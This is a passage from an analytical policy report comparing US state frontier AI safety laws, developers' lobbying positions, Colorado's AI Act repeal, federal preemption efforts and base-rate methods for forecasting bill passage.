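| Test for catastrophic risks | Required before release | Only a summary of the developer's own assessments | Same approach as California | Same approach as California | Independent evaluation every 120 days |
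| Don't release a model that is too risky | Proposed | Never included | Passed by the legislature, then cut | Never included | Not included |
| Be able to shut a model down | Proposed | Never included | Never included | Never included | Not included |
| Outside compliance audit | Yearly, from 2026 | Added for 2030, then cut | Considered, then cut | Yearly, from 2028 | Yearly |
| Whistleblower protection | Proposed | Kept | Not in the law | Kept | Proposed |
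| Consequences | State lawsuits over harm; penalties tied to computing costs | Fines up to $1 million | Fines up to $3 million, cut from $30 million | Fines up to $3 million | Fines up to $3 million |

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* found that the three enacted laws have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement. A comparison by the consulting firm KPMG (2026) treats audits as the main addition in Illinois. In October 2026, John Bailey's comparison for AEI described all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey supports this approach because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

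The Illinois audit is some evidence against the idea that only transparency duties survive. Legislators had dropped audits in both California and New York, and the same trade groups argued against them in Illinois. The audit also gives an outsider access to material the public never sees. But it checks whether a developer did what it said it would, so it mostly makes transparency duties more reliable. An auditor can't require a safer model, and a developer with a weak framework can pass.

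When Pritzker signed the bill, Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape it, said that a company could follow its own framework exactly and still release something dangerous.

Other states' 2026 laws suggest that requiring outside checks is still unusual. Kalkar and colleagues list four enacted measures on independent verification of AI:

- Illinois requires yearly audits.
- California's SB 813 lets organizations qualify as official AI evaluators, but doesn't make any developer use one.
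- Connecticut set up a pilot program with up to five evaluators.
- Virginia told a state commission to study the idea.

States will probably make frontier developers explain what they do and report what goes wrong, but so far only the Illinois measure also requires them to submit to a check. None of the three laws makes developers liable for the harm their models cause or bans the release of a model because it is too dangerous.

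The Illinois audit requirement may also be hard to remove. Developers can comply with the law by following an equivalent federal rule, but only if that rule requires independent audits that are at least as strict. A federal disclosure law without audits wouldn't qualify, although Congress could still preempt the Illinois law directly.

### How the developers' positions changed

In the table, a dash means that the company took no clear public position of its own.

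| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Sought an exemption | Welcomed the final deal | Supported | Opposes frequent reviews |
| Anthropic | Came close to endorsing | Endorsed | Welcomed the final deal | Supported | Supports |
| Google | Opposed | — | — | — | Opposes |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it a step in the right direction | — | — | — |
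| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Criticized | Opposed | — | — |

OpenAI's position changed the most. In 2024, it said frontier AI regulation belonged to the federal government. In April 2026, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee that the three states could lead by adopting matching laws, which would create a national standard in practice. According to MultiState, the company calls this "reverse federalism". MultiState described OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill as a sudden change of heart.

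Most of these positions would make sense if OpenAI mainly wants the same rules everywhere. It would then have had good reason to support the Illinois bill for copying California and New York, and to oppose the Massachusetts bill for differing from them. Fowler similarly argued in August that inconsistent rules cause confusion without making anyone safer. But a preference for uniform rules doesn't explain why OpenAI accepted Illinois's audit requirement, which neither California nor New York had. It may have judged that a check on its own framework was worth accepting to get a third similar law, especially with almost two years to prepare.

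Anthropic moved in the other direction, from asking for a weaker SB 1047 to supporting the strictest proposal so far. Between those positions, in June 2025, its co-founder Jack Clark said the RAISE Act was too broad and its fines were a danger to smaller companies.

Google's and Meta's positions are harder to determine because trade associations made many of the arguments after 2024, and an association's position may differ from a member's. Meta mildly praised SB 53 but set up its own political committee in California to support candidates who favor light AI regulation. Andreessen Horowitz has been the most consistent opponent, both directly and through the committee that campaigned against Bores.

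### Why did SB 53 become law when SB 1047 did not?

The legislature passed both bills, so a good explanation has to show why Newsom treated them differently. Transformer quoted Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, saying that Newsom "needs money from the tech industry", but that can't explain the change because it would have been just as true in 2024. The table compares six other explanations with what happened in all three states.

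| Explanation | California, 2024 and 2025 | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter duties | Fits well | Fits well | Fits, except for the audits |
| The governor's expert report | Fits well | No report of its own | No report of its own |
| Anthropic's support | Fits, but the change was small | Came after the legislature voted | Fits well |
| Less united opposition | Fits well | Fits at signing | Fits well |
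| Public opinion | Little sign of change | Hard to tell | Hard to tell |
| Federal inaction | Fits partly | Fits well | Fits well |

Lighter duties are the best-supported predictor of a bill's survival. Newsom signed SB 53, which had no liability, shutdown requirement or ban on releases. Hochul was willing to sign the RAISE Act after the release ban and the highest fines were removed. The New York legislature had already passed a version with the ban, so heavier duties can pass a legislature and still fail with a governor. Illinois shows that governors will accept some duties beyond disclosure, at least when the largest developers agree.

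Newsom's expert report probably helped too. Wiener added SB 53's main disclosure duties after the group had recommended that kind of policy, which made it awkward for Newsom to reject them. But the group also favored outside checks, and the Assembly removed the audits anyway, so the report doesn't explain the final text. Transformer noted that, apart from liability, the report's recommendations mostly resembled what Newsom had just vetoed. The report may therefore have mattered less for its ideas than for giving him a reason to sign a second bill. New York and Illinois didn't need their own reports, but they could copy laws that had already benefited from California's.

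Anthropic's support is a weaker explanation. The company had already come close to endorsing SB 1047, so its position changed only in degree between 2024 and 2025. It endorsed SB 53 after the California Senate's unanimous vote, and New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act without its support. Anthropic's support could still have influenced the governors.

The change among the other developers was larger. OpenAI, Google and Meta all fought SB 1047 under their own names, but none fought SB 53 as hard. They probably objected less because SB 53 imposed lighter duties, so the split was probably partly a result of the weaker bill. Illinois is better evidence that a split itself matters, because OpenAI and Anthropic supported a bill with a duty that had failed twice.

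Public opinion explains very little, since Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even though most Californians seem to have supported it. The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, found that support rose from 59% to 70% during the summer of 2024. A poll for one of the bill's sponsors put support at 77% in May. The California Chamber of Commerce found only 28% in favor and 46% against, but it first told respondents that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines. The bill applied only to models costing far more than most startups could afford.

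Public opinion may have mattered more by 2026. Kalkar and colleagues cite a national poll in which 86% of Americans wanted mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if that slowed development. But the question differed from those asked in California, so the result doesn't show that opinion had changed.

All three governors who signed a law pointed to the lack of federal rules. In 2024, President Biden's executive order required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. That July, the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation (Dunne 2026, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*). These changes gave states more reason to act and less reason to fear that Congress would immediately override them. But Congress hadn't passed a frontier AI law in 2024 either,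 and politicians often cite federal inaction to justify something they already want to do.

### Why so few cases can't settle it

Only one of the four bills was vetoed, so anything true only of SB 1047 will seem to explain the veto. Suppose six factors have nothing to do with the outcome, and a coin toss decides whether each is present in each case. The chance that a particular factor is absent for SB 1047 and present for the three laws is (1/2)^4, or 1 in 16. The chance that at least one of the six fits perfectly by chance is 1 − (15/16)^6, or about 32%.

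The real explanations also overlap in time. Between September 2024 and September 2025, the duties got lighter, the expert report came out, Anthropic became more supportive, other developers quieted down and federal policy changed. Comparing the two California bills holds the governor and sponsor fixed, but it can't separate the effects of these changes.

The New York and Illinois laws are weaker evidence of what makes these bills pass than they seem, because they weren't independent of California's. The New Republic says New York replicated SB 53, and Dunne says the three laws appear to be "an intentionally coordinated set". California's law already imposed most of the same duties on developers, so a second or third similar law added little burden. Some of the later success may therefore be a result of the first law.

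Massachusetts could be a more useful test because its proposal imposes a heavier duty and the largest developers are split over it. The proposal goes beyond the published safety frameworks that CSIS describes as an emerging consensus among state bills. If the required evaluations become law unchanged, lighter duties will look less important to a bill's survival, and Anthropic's support will look more important. If they don't, it will be hard to know why, because the economic development bill that contains them could fail over something unrelated to AI.

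## Can opponents undo or replace a law after it passes?

Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, became law in May 2024 even though much of the technology industry had asked for changes or a veto. Two years later the legislature repealed it and passed a narrower law. The original never took effect, so it failed the third test of survival. It mainly concerned discrimination rather than catastrophic risk, but it is the clearest American example of an AI law being repealed and replaced after the governor signed it.

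Opponents of an enacted law have six main ways to weaken or remove it.

| Route | Who has to act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The legislature | Colorado moved the start of its AI Act from February to June 2026 |
| Amendment | The legislature | Industry groups asked for changes to California's privacy law within two months |
| Repeal | The legislature | Colorado replaced its AI Act in 2026 |
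| Litigation | A judge | Manufacturers overturned most of the federal asbestos ban |
| Weak enforcement | An agency or attorney general | EPA tested few chemicals under the 1976 law |
| Preemption | Congress | Several bills in 2026 would have displaced state frontier AI laws |

A bill to repeal, amend or delay a law has to pass the same veto points as any other bill, but legislators can vote for a delay without deciding which side is right. An attorney general can stop enforcing a law without a vote, and outsiders may not notice. If the office that receives incident reports has no staff to read them, the law will have very little effect even though it has not been repealed.

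### How Colorado replaced its AI Act

Colorado's 2024 law would have required those who develop AI for decisions such as hiring and lending, and companies that use it, to assess and manage the risk of discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it "with reservations", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill* reported that he asked legislators to "significantly improve" the law before it took effect.

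Opponents responded to the invitation within a week. In AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024), trade associations thanked Polis for his concerns and complained that legislators had not addressed most of the associations' own.

Attempts to change or postpone the law failed in the 2025 regular session. Polis then put it on the agenda of a special session that August, which he had called mainly to close a $750 million budget shortfall. Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act* counted four competing bills and more than 150 lobbyists.

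By Sunday, August 24, consumer groups, unions, educators and some businesses seemed to have a deal. It collapsed the next morning, mainly over how liable developers and users of AI should be for discrimination, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the 2024 law, said the technology industry would rather go back to that law than accept the compromise. The Business Software Alliance told Kiowa County Press that the deal "fell short".

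Rodriguez changed his bill so that it only delayed Colorado's AI Act, from February 1 to June 30, 2026. The House passed it 48–14, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Legislature Passes a Five-Month Delay for Colorado’s AI Act* (2025). Representative Brianna Titone, another lead sponsor, took her name off the bill in protest.

The delay turned out to matter a lot, although Business Law Today was right at the time that the technology industry hadn't won, because the law was still standing. The delay moved the law's start date past the next legislative session, which ran from January to May 2026. Without it, companies would have had to comply from February, and legislators would have been voting to take away protections people already had.

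In October 2025, Polis set up a work group that included consumer groups, hospitals, school districts, large technology companies and venture capitalists. The group unanimously supported a replacement in March 2026, according to CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026), a history of Colorado's AI bills.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 law on April 9, and the Justice Department (2026) joined the case two weeks later. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it would require companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups but exempt systems designed to increase diversity.

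Colorado's attorney general agreed to hold off on enforcement before a court had ruled on xAI's request to suspend the law. A federal judge then barred the office from pursuing any violation that occurred before a ruling on that request or within two weeks after the ruling. The order also covered any replacement passed that session, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

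Rodriguez introduced the replacement on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records votes of 34–1 in the Senate and 57–6 in the House. The 2024 law had passed by 28–7 and 41–22, according to LegiScan.

The new law drops the duties to manage risk and assess a system's effects. Instead, companies must tell people when software plays a significant part in an important decision, and explain the decision if it goes against them. People can correct wrong data and ask for a human review of the result. Until 2030, companies will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue.

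The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) objected that the replacement removed important safety and testing requirements. Rodriguez told CBS News that the original was "pretty aggressive" and that he may have been ahead of his time (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

The lawsuit probably had some influence. The rewrite left out the diversity provision that the Justice Department had challenged, according to Bloomberg Government's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). But the work group published its draft three weeks before xAI sued, so the lawsuit can't explain why the risk assessments were removed.

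Governor Polis's support is a better explanation. He had wanted to change the law since the day he signed it, and Baumgartner and colleagues' federal models suggest that existing policy is vulnerable when the administration pushes for change. Even with his support, opponents needed two years and three legislative sessions to get the law changed.

### What Europe delayed

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, with duties that start in stages. Its rules for "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them in a package called the digital omnibus. The new deadline would be December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready.

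In May 2026, EU bodies reached a political agreement on a delay, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Goodwin lists the agreement among the concerns about overregulation that led to Colorado's new law, but the Colorado work group had published its draft two months earlier.

The Commission's proposal didn't postpone the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. These duties are the closest European equivalent of the American frontier AI laws. In both Colorado and Europe, then, the duties at risk were ones that companies didn't yet have to meet. The Commission may also have treated the general-purpose duties differently from the high-risk rules because they fall on a few large developers, most of which had signed a voluntary code on how to comply, while the high-risk rules reach many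 ordinary businesses.

If a law is most likely to be undone or replaced before it takes effect, the Illinois audit requirement is the most vulnerable duty in the enacted frontier laws, because it doesn't start until 2028. Opponents of SB 53 had only three months between when it was signed and when it took effect.

### Two failed attempts to suspend state AI laws

Companies that oppose several state laws can ask Congress to override them all at once. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The Senate can pass this kind of bill with a simple majority, so supporters of the moratorium didn't need the usual 60 votes.

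Senate Republicans tied the moratorium to federal broadband money to fit the rules on what a budget bill may contain. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, then withdrew her support. On July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision.

The margin exaggerates opposition to the moratorium, because Cruz himself voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. But the moratorium needed only a simple majority, so its failure is stronger evidence of weak support than falling short of 60 votes would have been.

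By November, Republican lawmakers were seeking support for similar language, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). House Majority Leader Steve Scalise wanted to put it in the annual defense bill, and President Trump endorsed the effort. In early December, Scalise conceded the defense bill wasn't the "best place" for it.

Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credits the defeat to an unusual coalition of child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and left-wing politicians such as Senator Bernie Sanders. They agreed on little except that Congress shouldn't suspend state laws without replacing them with a strong federal standard. This fits Junk's finding that diverse coalitions help on issues that attract a lot of attention.

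The defeats also meant that the industry had to concede more to get preemption. Transformer noted that Nathan Leamer, who runs a group funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, had by then endorsed a framework that the industry would have considered too broad six months earlier.

### What the executive order achieved

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days and withhold some broadband funding from the states that had them (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

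Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* reported that the trade groups NetChoice and the Consumer Technology Association welcomed the order. But Phillips Lytle (2026) pointed out that the order did not itself prohibit any state AI law. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so someone has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute.

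The results so far are modest. The Justice Department joined xAI's case in Colorado, whose AI Act was the only state law the order named (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. Colorado had repealed its law by then (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). EPIC told the commission that it lacked authority to preempt state law.

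The department also backed xAI against a Minnesota law that bans AI tools for making fake nude images and sets penalties of $500,000 per violation. In September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law. Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*, called the decision a defeat for the Justice Department as well. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing and the lack of irreparable harm. xAI has appealed.

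Neither case is very informative about frontier AI laws. The equal protection argument depends on rules about discrimination, which SB 53 and similar laws don't contain. xAI's free speech challenge to California's training-data law is a closer parallel, because frontier laws also make developers publish information.

The order didn't stop states from legislating. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act later the same month, and Illinois enacted its law the following July. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) found that states were regulating more, though with narrower bills than before. Levy attributes the narrowing to governors having vetoed or otherwise derailed broader bills, though the threat of lawsuits may also have contributed.

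### Federal bills that would replace state laws

In 2026, the debate in Congress moved from suspending state laws to replacing them. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the draft would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years.

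Industry, civil society and labor groups opposed the draft, even though the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called it the best chance yet for significant federal action. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

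Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version in July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. In October, Politico published a confidential draft of a different bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The table compares the proposals. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, and Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) describes Anthropic's draft.

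| Proposal | New federal duties | State laws it would block | State laws it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | None on AI safety | Most AI regulation, for ten years | General laws that don't single out AI |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Address and disclose catastrophic risks | Laws aimed at developing AI models, for three years | Laws aimed at other things, such as how people use AI |
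| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Outside evaluation of models and company practices | New duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | General laws, rules for users of AI, protection of minors, state purchasing |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Outside evaluation; a court can block a model | Laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports | Child-safety and civil-rights laws |

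Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, concluded that both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would preempt the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Hashim reached this conclusion even though the FRONTIER Act's phrase "new substantive obligations" might seem to spare existing laws.

The exchange could still give California stricter rules overall, because SB 53 doesn't require outside evaluation. Massachusetts would lose more, because either bill would probably rule out the evaluations every 120 days that the state's Senate approved, even though Anthropic supports the Massachusetts proposal.

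On November 19, Trahan published an outline that called for "floor preemption", in which federal law sets a minimum and states can keep or pass stricter rules but not weaker ones. That would protect the Illinois audit if federal law required less. It would also give companies much less of the uniformity they want, which could reduce industry support for the bill.

Senators were negotiating separately. The Senate draft that Stan described would also override state AI laws. In September, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, publicly raised concerns about the talks. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described disagreement over how far the bill should go but still considered the bill the most likely way for Congress to act that year. By the end of September, Congress seemed unlikely to act before the elections, according to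 News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

### Why safety groups attacked Anthropic's draft

Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers' models. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. To block a model, Commerce would have to convince a federal court that the danger was foreseeable and imminent, and could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

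Critics had three main objections:

- Evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits.
- The court would owe no deference to Commerce or the evaluators. It would have to weigh the harm from blocking a model, but the draft didn't tell it to weigh the harm from letting the model out.
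- Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. With state laws preempted too, only Congress could make the rules stricter.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model than it is now, because it also barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. None of the three state frontier laws gives a state the power to suspend a model, so the clause would mainly prevent future laws that do and court orders based on older laws. Losing those options could still be serious if models become much more dangerous.

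There is a reasonable case for involving a judge, because an administration could use a power to block models against a developer it disliked. Hashim, who is very critical of the draft, describes Anthropic as a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch". But that risk doesn't explain why the court should consider the costs on only one side. Hashim also says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, loss of containment and AI that automates AI research.

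Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other objections.

### One federal standard or state authority?

Supporters of a federal standard argue that AI models are national products and that companies shouldn't have to follow what the executive order called "50 different regulatory regimes". States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, up more than 50% in a year, according to S&P Global. One large state can also set rules for everyone. A letter from Representatives Evans and Langworthy accused New York of becoming a "de facto national regulator" through the RAISE Act, although people in other states can't vote for New York's legislators.

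The patchwork argument is weaker for frontier AI than for AI in general. Most of those 145 laws have nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and the three frontier laws are nearly identical. The argument would become stronger if states followed Massachusetts and each demanded different tests. A federal agency could also do things that states can't do well, such as testing models against classified information about weapons.

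The best argument for state authority is that it provides a backup to federal regulation. After the 2016 chemical law, a lenient EPA could weaken protection nationwide, and a lenient Commerce Department could do the same for AI. States have also acted while Congress has not. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, argued that a law preempting state rules should at least create a federal system that can change over time.

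Floor preemption is meant to provide both a national minimum and a backup, but it depends on deciding which law is stricter. Suppose federal law requires one thorough evaluation before a model's release, and a state requires a lighter audit every year. Either could reasonably count as more protective. Courts would have to settle such disputes, and companies could use the uncertainty to challenge state laws.

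### Does the status quo advantage now protect state laws?

Once a law takes effect, the burden of changing the status quo shifts to its opponents. For example, companies that want Congress to override SB 53 need a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and a president willing to sign.

The federal record so far suggests that enacted laws do have this protection. Preemption failed twice in 2025 despite the president's support and a well-funded industry campaign. In Baumgartner and colleagues' models, defenders of existing policy have worse than even odds when the president opposes them. The state laws did better than those odds suggest, but two attempts are too few to contradict the models.

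The protection is weaker over a long period because challengers can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 15% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.85^5, or about 56%. Real attempts aren't independent, and supporters of preemption may learn from each failure what they have to offer. They seem to have done so between 2025, when they offered states nothing in return, and 2026, when the main bills included federal safety duties.

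Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections, so from January 2027 they can block a moratorium that offers no federal protection. But Trump can veto a strict federal law, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that this creates an opening for light regulation that both sides could accept. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts that state laws will continue to differ but suggests that the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

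If the two sides can't agree, the state laws stay in force. Delay therefore helps the laws' supporters in Congress, as it helped industry before the laws passed. Companies also have a reason to offer more than they did in 2025, especially if states begin to pass stricter laws. The chemical industry accepted a stronger federal law in 2016 under similar pressure.

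## How can the chances of a new AI safety bill be estimated?

The usual way to estimate a bill's chances is to start with how often similar bills become law, then adjust for whatever is unusual about this one. Both steps are imprecise for frontier AI safety bills, because published passage rates for AI bills range from 2% to 21% and nobody has measured how large most of the adjustments should be. The calculation is still useful because it makes forecasters put a number on each piece of evidence, so others can dispute specific numbers.

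### How often AI bills become law

The highest enactment rate comes from a Vanderbilt University database, which Winters and Weiland (2025) used in *Debunking The Deregulators* to count 1,065 state AI bills active in 2025. By August 11, 219 of them had become law. The Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader* cites the National Conference of State Legislatures for a similar number of bills that year but only about 100 enacted or adopted measures. Winters and Weiland also mention a much narrower tracker from the privacy association IAPP, which covers only bills that would regulate private companies in general. Dawson, Desouza and colleagues (2025) used a tracker from the think tank Brookings in *How different states are approaching AI*.

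*From Proposals to Enactment*, by Khan, Rushdi and Akengin, covers 150 AI bills in Congress. Three became law, none of them about AI safety, and 89 stalled in committee.

| Sample | Bills | Became law | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt, states, to August 11, 2025 | 1,065 | 219 | 21% |
| IAPP, states, to July 2025 | 56 | 6 | 11% |
| National Conference of State Legislatures, 2025 | Over 1,000 | About 100 | About 10% |
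| Brookings, states, to June 27, 2025 | 260 | 22 | 8% |
| Congress, 2017 to August 2025 | 150 | 3 | 2% |

The three enacted AI bills in the Congress study are a safer starting point for an estimate than the study's best-known figure. That figure is the 4.23% of AI bills that reached a final outcome, meaning Congress passed them or voted them down, compared with 6.25% of all bills. But the study's own breakdown shows only four such AI bills out of 150, or 2.7%.

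### Why the state rates differ

The four state samples all describe 2025, so most of the differences must come from how people counted.

One reason is when the bills were counted. When Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) returned to the Brookings tracker on October 20 for *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, it held 386 bills. States had by then passed 44 bills in the "responsible governance" category alone, twice the total across all categories in June. The Vanderbilt count has a similar problem. Winters and Weiland treat the other 846 bills as failures, but some were still moving in August, including California's SB 53, which was waiting for a final vote.

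The definition of an AI bill matters at least as much. Many of the 1,000 or more bills would only set up a task force or provide money, so *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000+ AI state bills* argues that the total is misleading. Such bills pass more easily. In the October data, 38.6% of the governance bills had passed, compared with 15.5% of those on transparency. Some trackers may also include resolutions, which *How Predictable is Your State?* (2018) found were much more likely than bills to reach a floor vote.

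Duplicate bills lower the share of bills that become law. A New York proposal usually has a Senate bill and an Assembly bill, as the 2026 proposal on lobbying disclosure did, and at most one of them becomes law. Illinois' SB 3312 and SB 315 overlapped in a similar way. A proposal's chance of becoming law is therefore higher than the rate for individual bills.

An estimate also depends on which states it includes. Winters and Weiland's figures imply that 30% of AI bills became law in states that Donald Trump won in 2024 and 13% elsewhere. Some of this gap is due to California, where the governor signs many bills in September and October. Wealthier and Democratic-leaning states also introduce more AI bills, according to *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), and a legislature that considers more bills may pass a smaller share of them.

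For a frontier AI bill in a large state, a starting estimate of 10% to 20% seems reasonable. The IAPP sample is probably the closest match because its bills would regulate companies, but six of the 56 became law, so one or two more would change the rate noticeably.

### What the samples say about passage

The largest study, *The Bottleneck in AI Governance* by Khan, Akengin and colleagues, analyzed 1,419 AI bills from all 50 states between 2017 and 2026. Its two-stage model first estimates what gets a bill to a floor vote and then what gets it enacted. Referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to a floor vote, while cross-party alignment mattered most for enactment.

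They also found that states enact AI laws at eight times the federal rate. With a 2% rate in Congress, that would put the state rate at 16%, which is within the range of the other state samples.

The committee result fits Butler and Miller's finding that lobbying works mostly by keeping bills off the agenda. *Regulating AI* (2026) cites research in which states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws, so the committee result doesn't mean that states should avoid having them. Many of those committees study AI and publish reports, which is a different job from deciding which bills advance.

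The Congress study found that bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall. Adjusting a forecast for this surprising result would be unwise, because the sample included only three enacted bills, too few to show much about what gets a bill enacted. The number of sponsors also doesn't show how varied they are, which is what mattered in Lorenz's study of congressional committees.

None of these studies reports a separate rate for frontier safety bills or how much organized opposition changes a bill's chances. Denford and colleagues come closest in their study of which bills pass. They found that high-income states with Democratic-leaning voters tended not to pass AI bills, and speculated that powerful technology companies there persuade legislators to stall them. However, they measured income, education, business conditions and party but did not measure lobbying.

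*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, examines lobbying through a survey of 129 state legislators and four case studies of AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Early AI bills often had support from both parties, but this became less common as lobbying became more coordinated and proposals became stricter. Because all four case studies were of enacted bills, they can't show what opponents stopped.

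News reports fill some of the gap. Pluribus News' *AI regulation faces mounting hurdles* reported in May 2025 that bills similar to Colorado's AI Act had failed in Georgia, Iowa, Maryland and New Mexico, and that legislators in Texas and Connecticut had cut or rewritten the discrimination rules in theirs. The sponsor of a vetoed Virginia bill described "lots of coordinated effort" against such legislation. These bills faced many of the same opponents as frontier bills.

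Frontier bills have done better, since governors signed three of the four that reached them. That rate applies only to bills that have already passed a legislature. A standard correction for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives four out of six, or 67%.

### From a base rate to an estimate

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen. A 20% chance is 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or odds of 0.25. The forecaster multiplies the odds by a factor for each piece of evidence, then converts the result back into a probability:

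probability = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

Each factor compares how common the evidence is among bills that succeed and bills that fail:

factor = share of enacted bills with this feature ÷ share of failed bills with it

Suppose every enacted bill first wins committee approval and 40% of failed bills do too. Committee approval then has a factor of 1 ÷ 0.40, or 2.5. A factor above 1 raises the estimate, and a factor below 1 lowers it.

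The table shows an estimate for a hypothetical frontier AI bill in a large state. The estimate starts from 20%, about the Vanderbilt rate. All the factors are judgments, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones.

| Evidence | Factor | Odds | Chance of enactment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | | 0.25 | 20% |
| A specialist committee has approved the bill | 2.5 | 0.63 | 38% |
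| Members of both parties sponsor it | 1.5 | 0.94 | 48% |
| Trade associations campaign against it | 0.6 | 0.56 | 36% |
| The governor has asked for a law of this kind | 2 | 1.13 | 53% |

The factor of 0.6 for opposition is close to what Meng and Rode's climate study implies, since a fall from 55% to 42% multiplies the odds by 0.59. This factor makes sense only because the bill has already cleared a committee.

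A forecaster should judge whether a bill has a real chance of passing before counting its opponents against it. In the earlier example of 1,000 invented bills, opponents mostly ignored hopeless bills, so a forecaster who knew nothing else about a bill should have multiplied its odds of passing by about 3.7 on learning that it had opponents. If the forecaster knew that the bill was one of the 200 with a real chance, the right multiplier was about 0.6.

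The estimate doesn't need a separate factor for a feature that nearly every bill shares. For example, almost every state bill needs a governor's approval, so the base rate already includes the ordinary risk of a veto.

### How double counting inflates the answer

Multiplying factors is valid only if each one adds new information. A friendly governor and weak opposition both seem to improve a bill's chances, but opponents may have given up because the governor is friendly.

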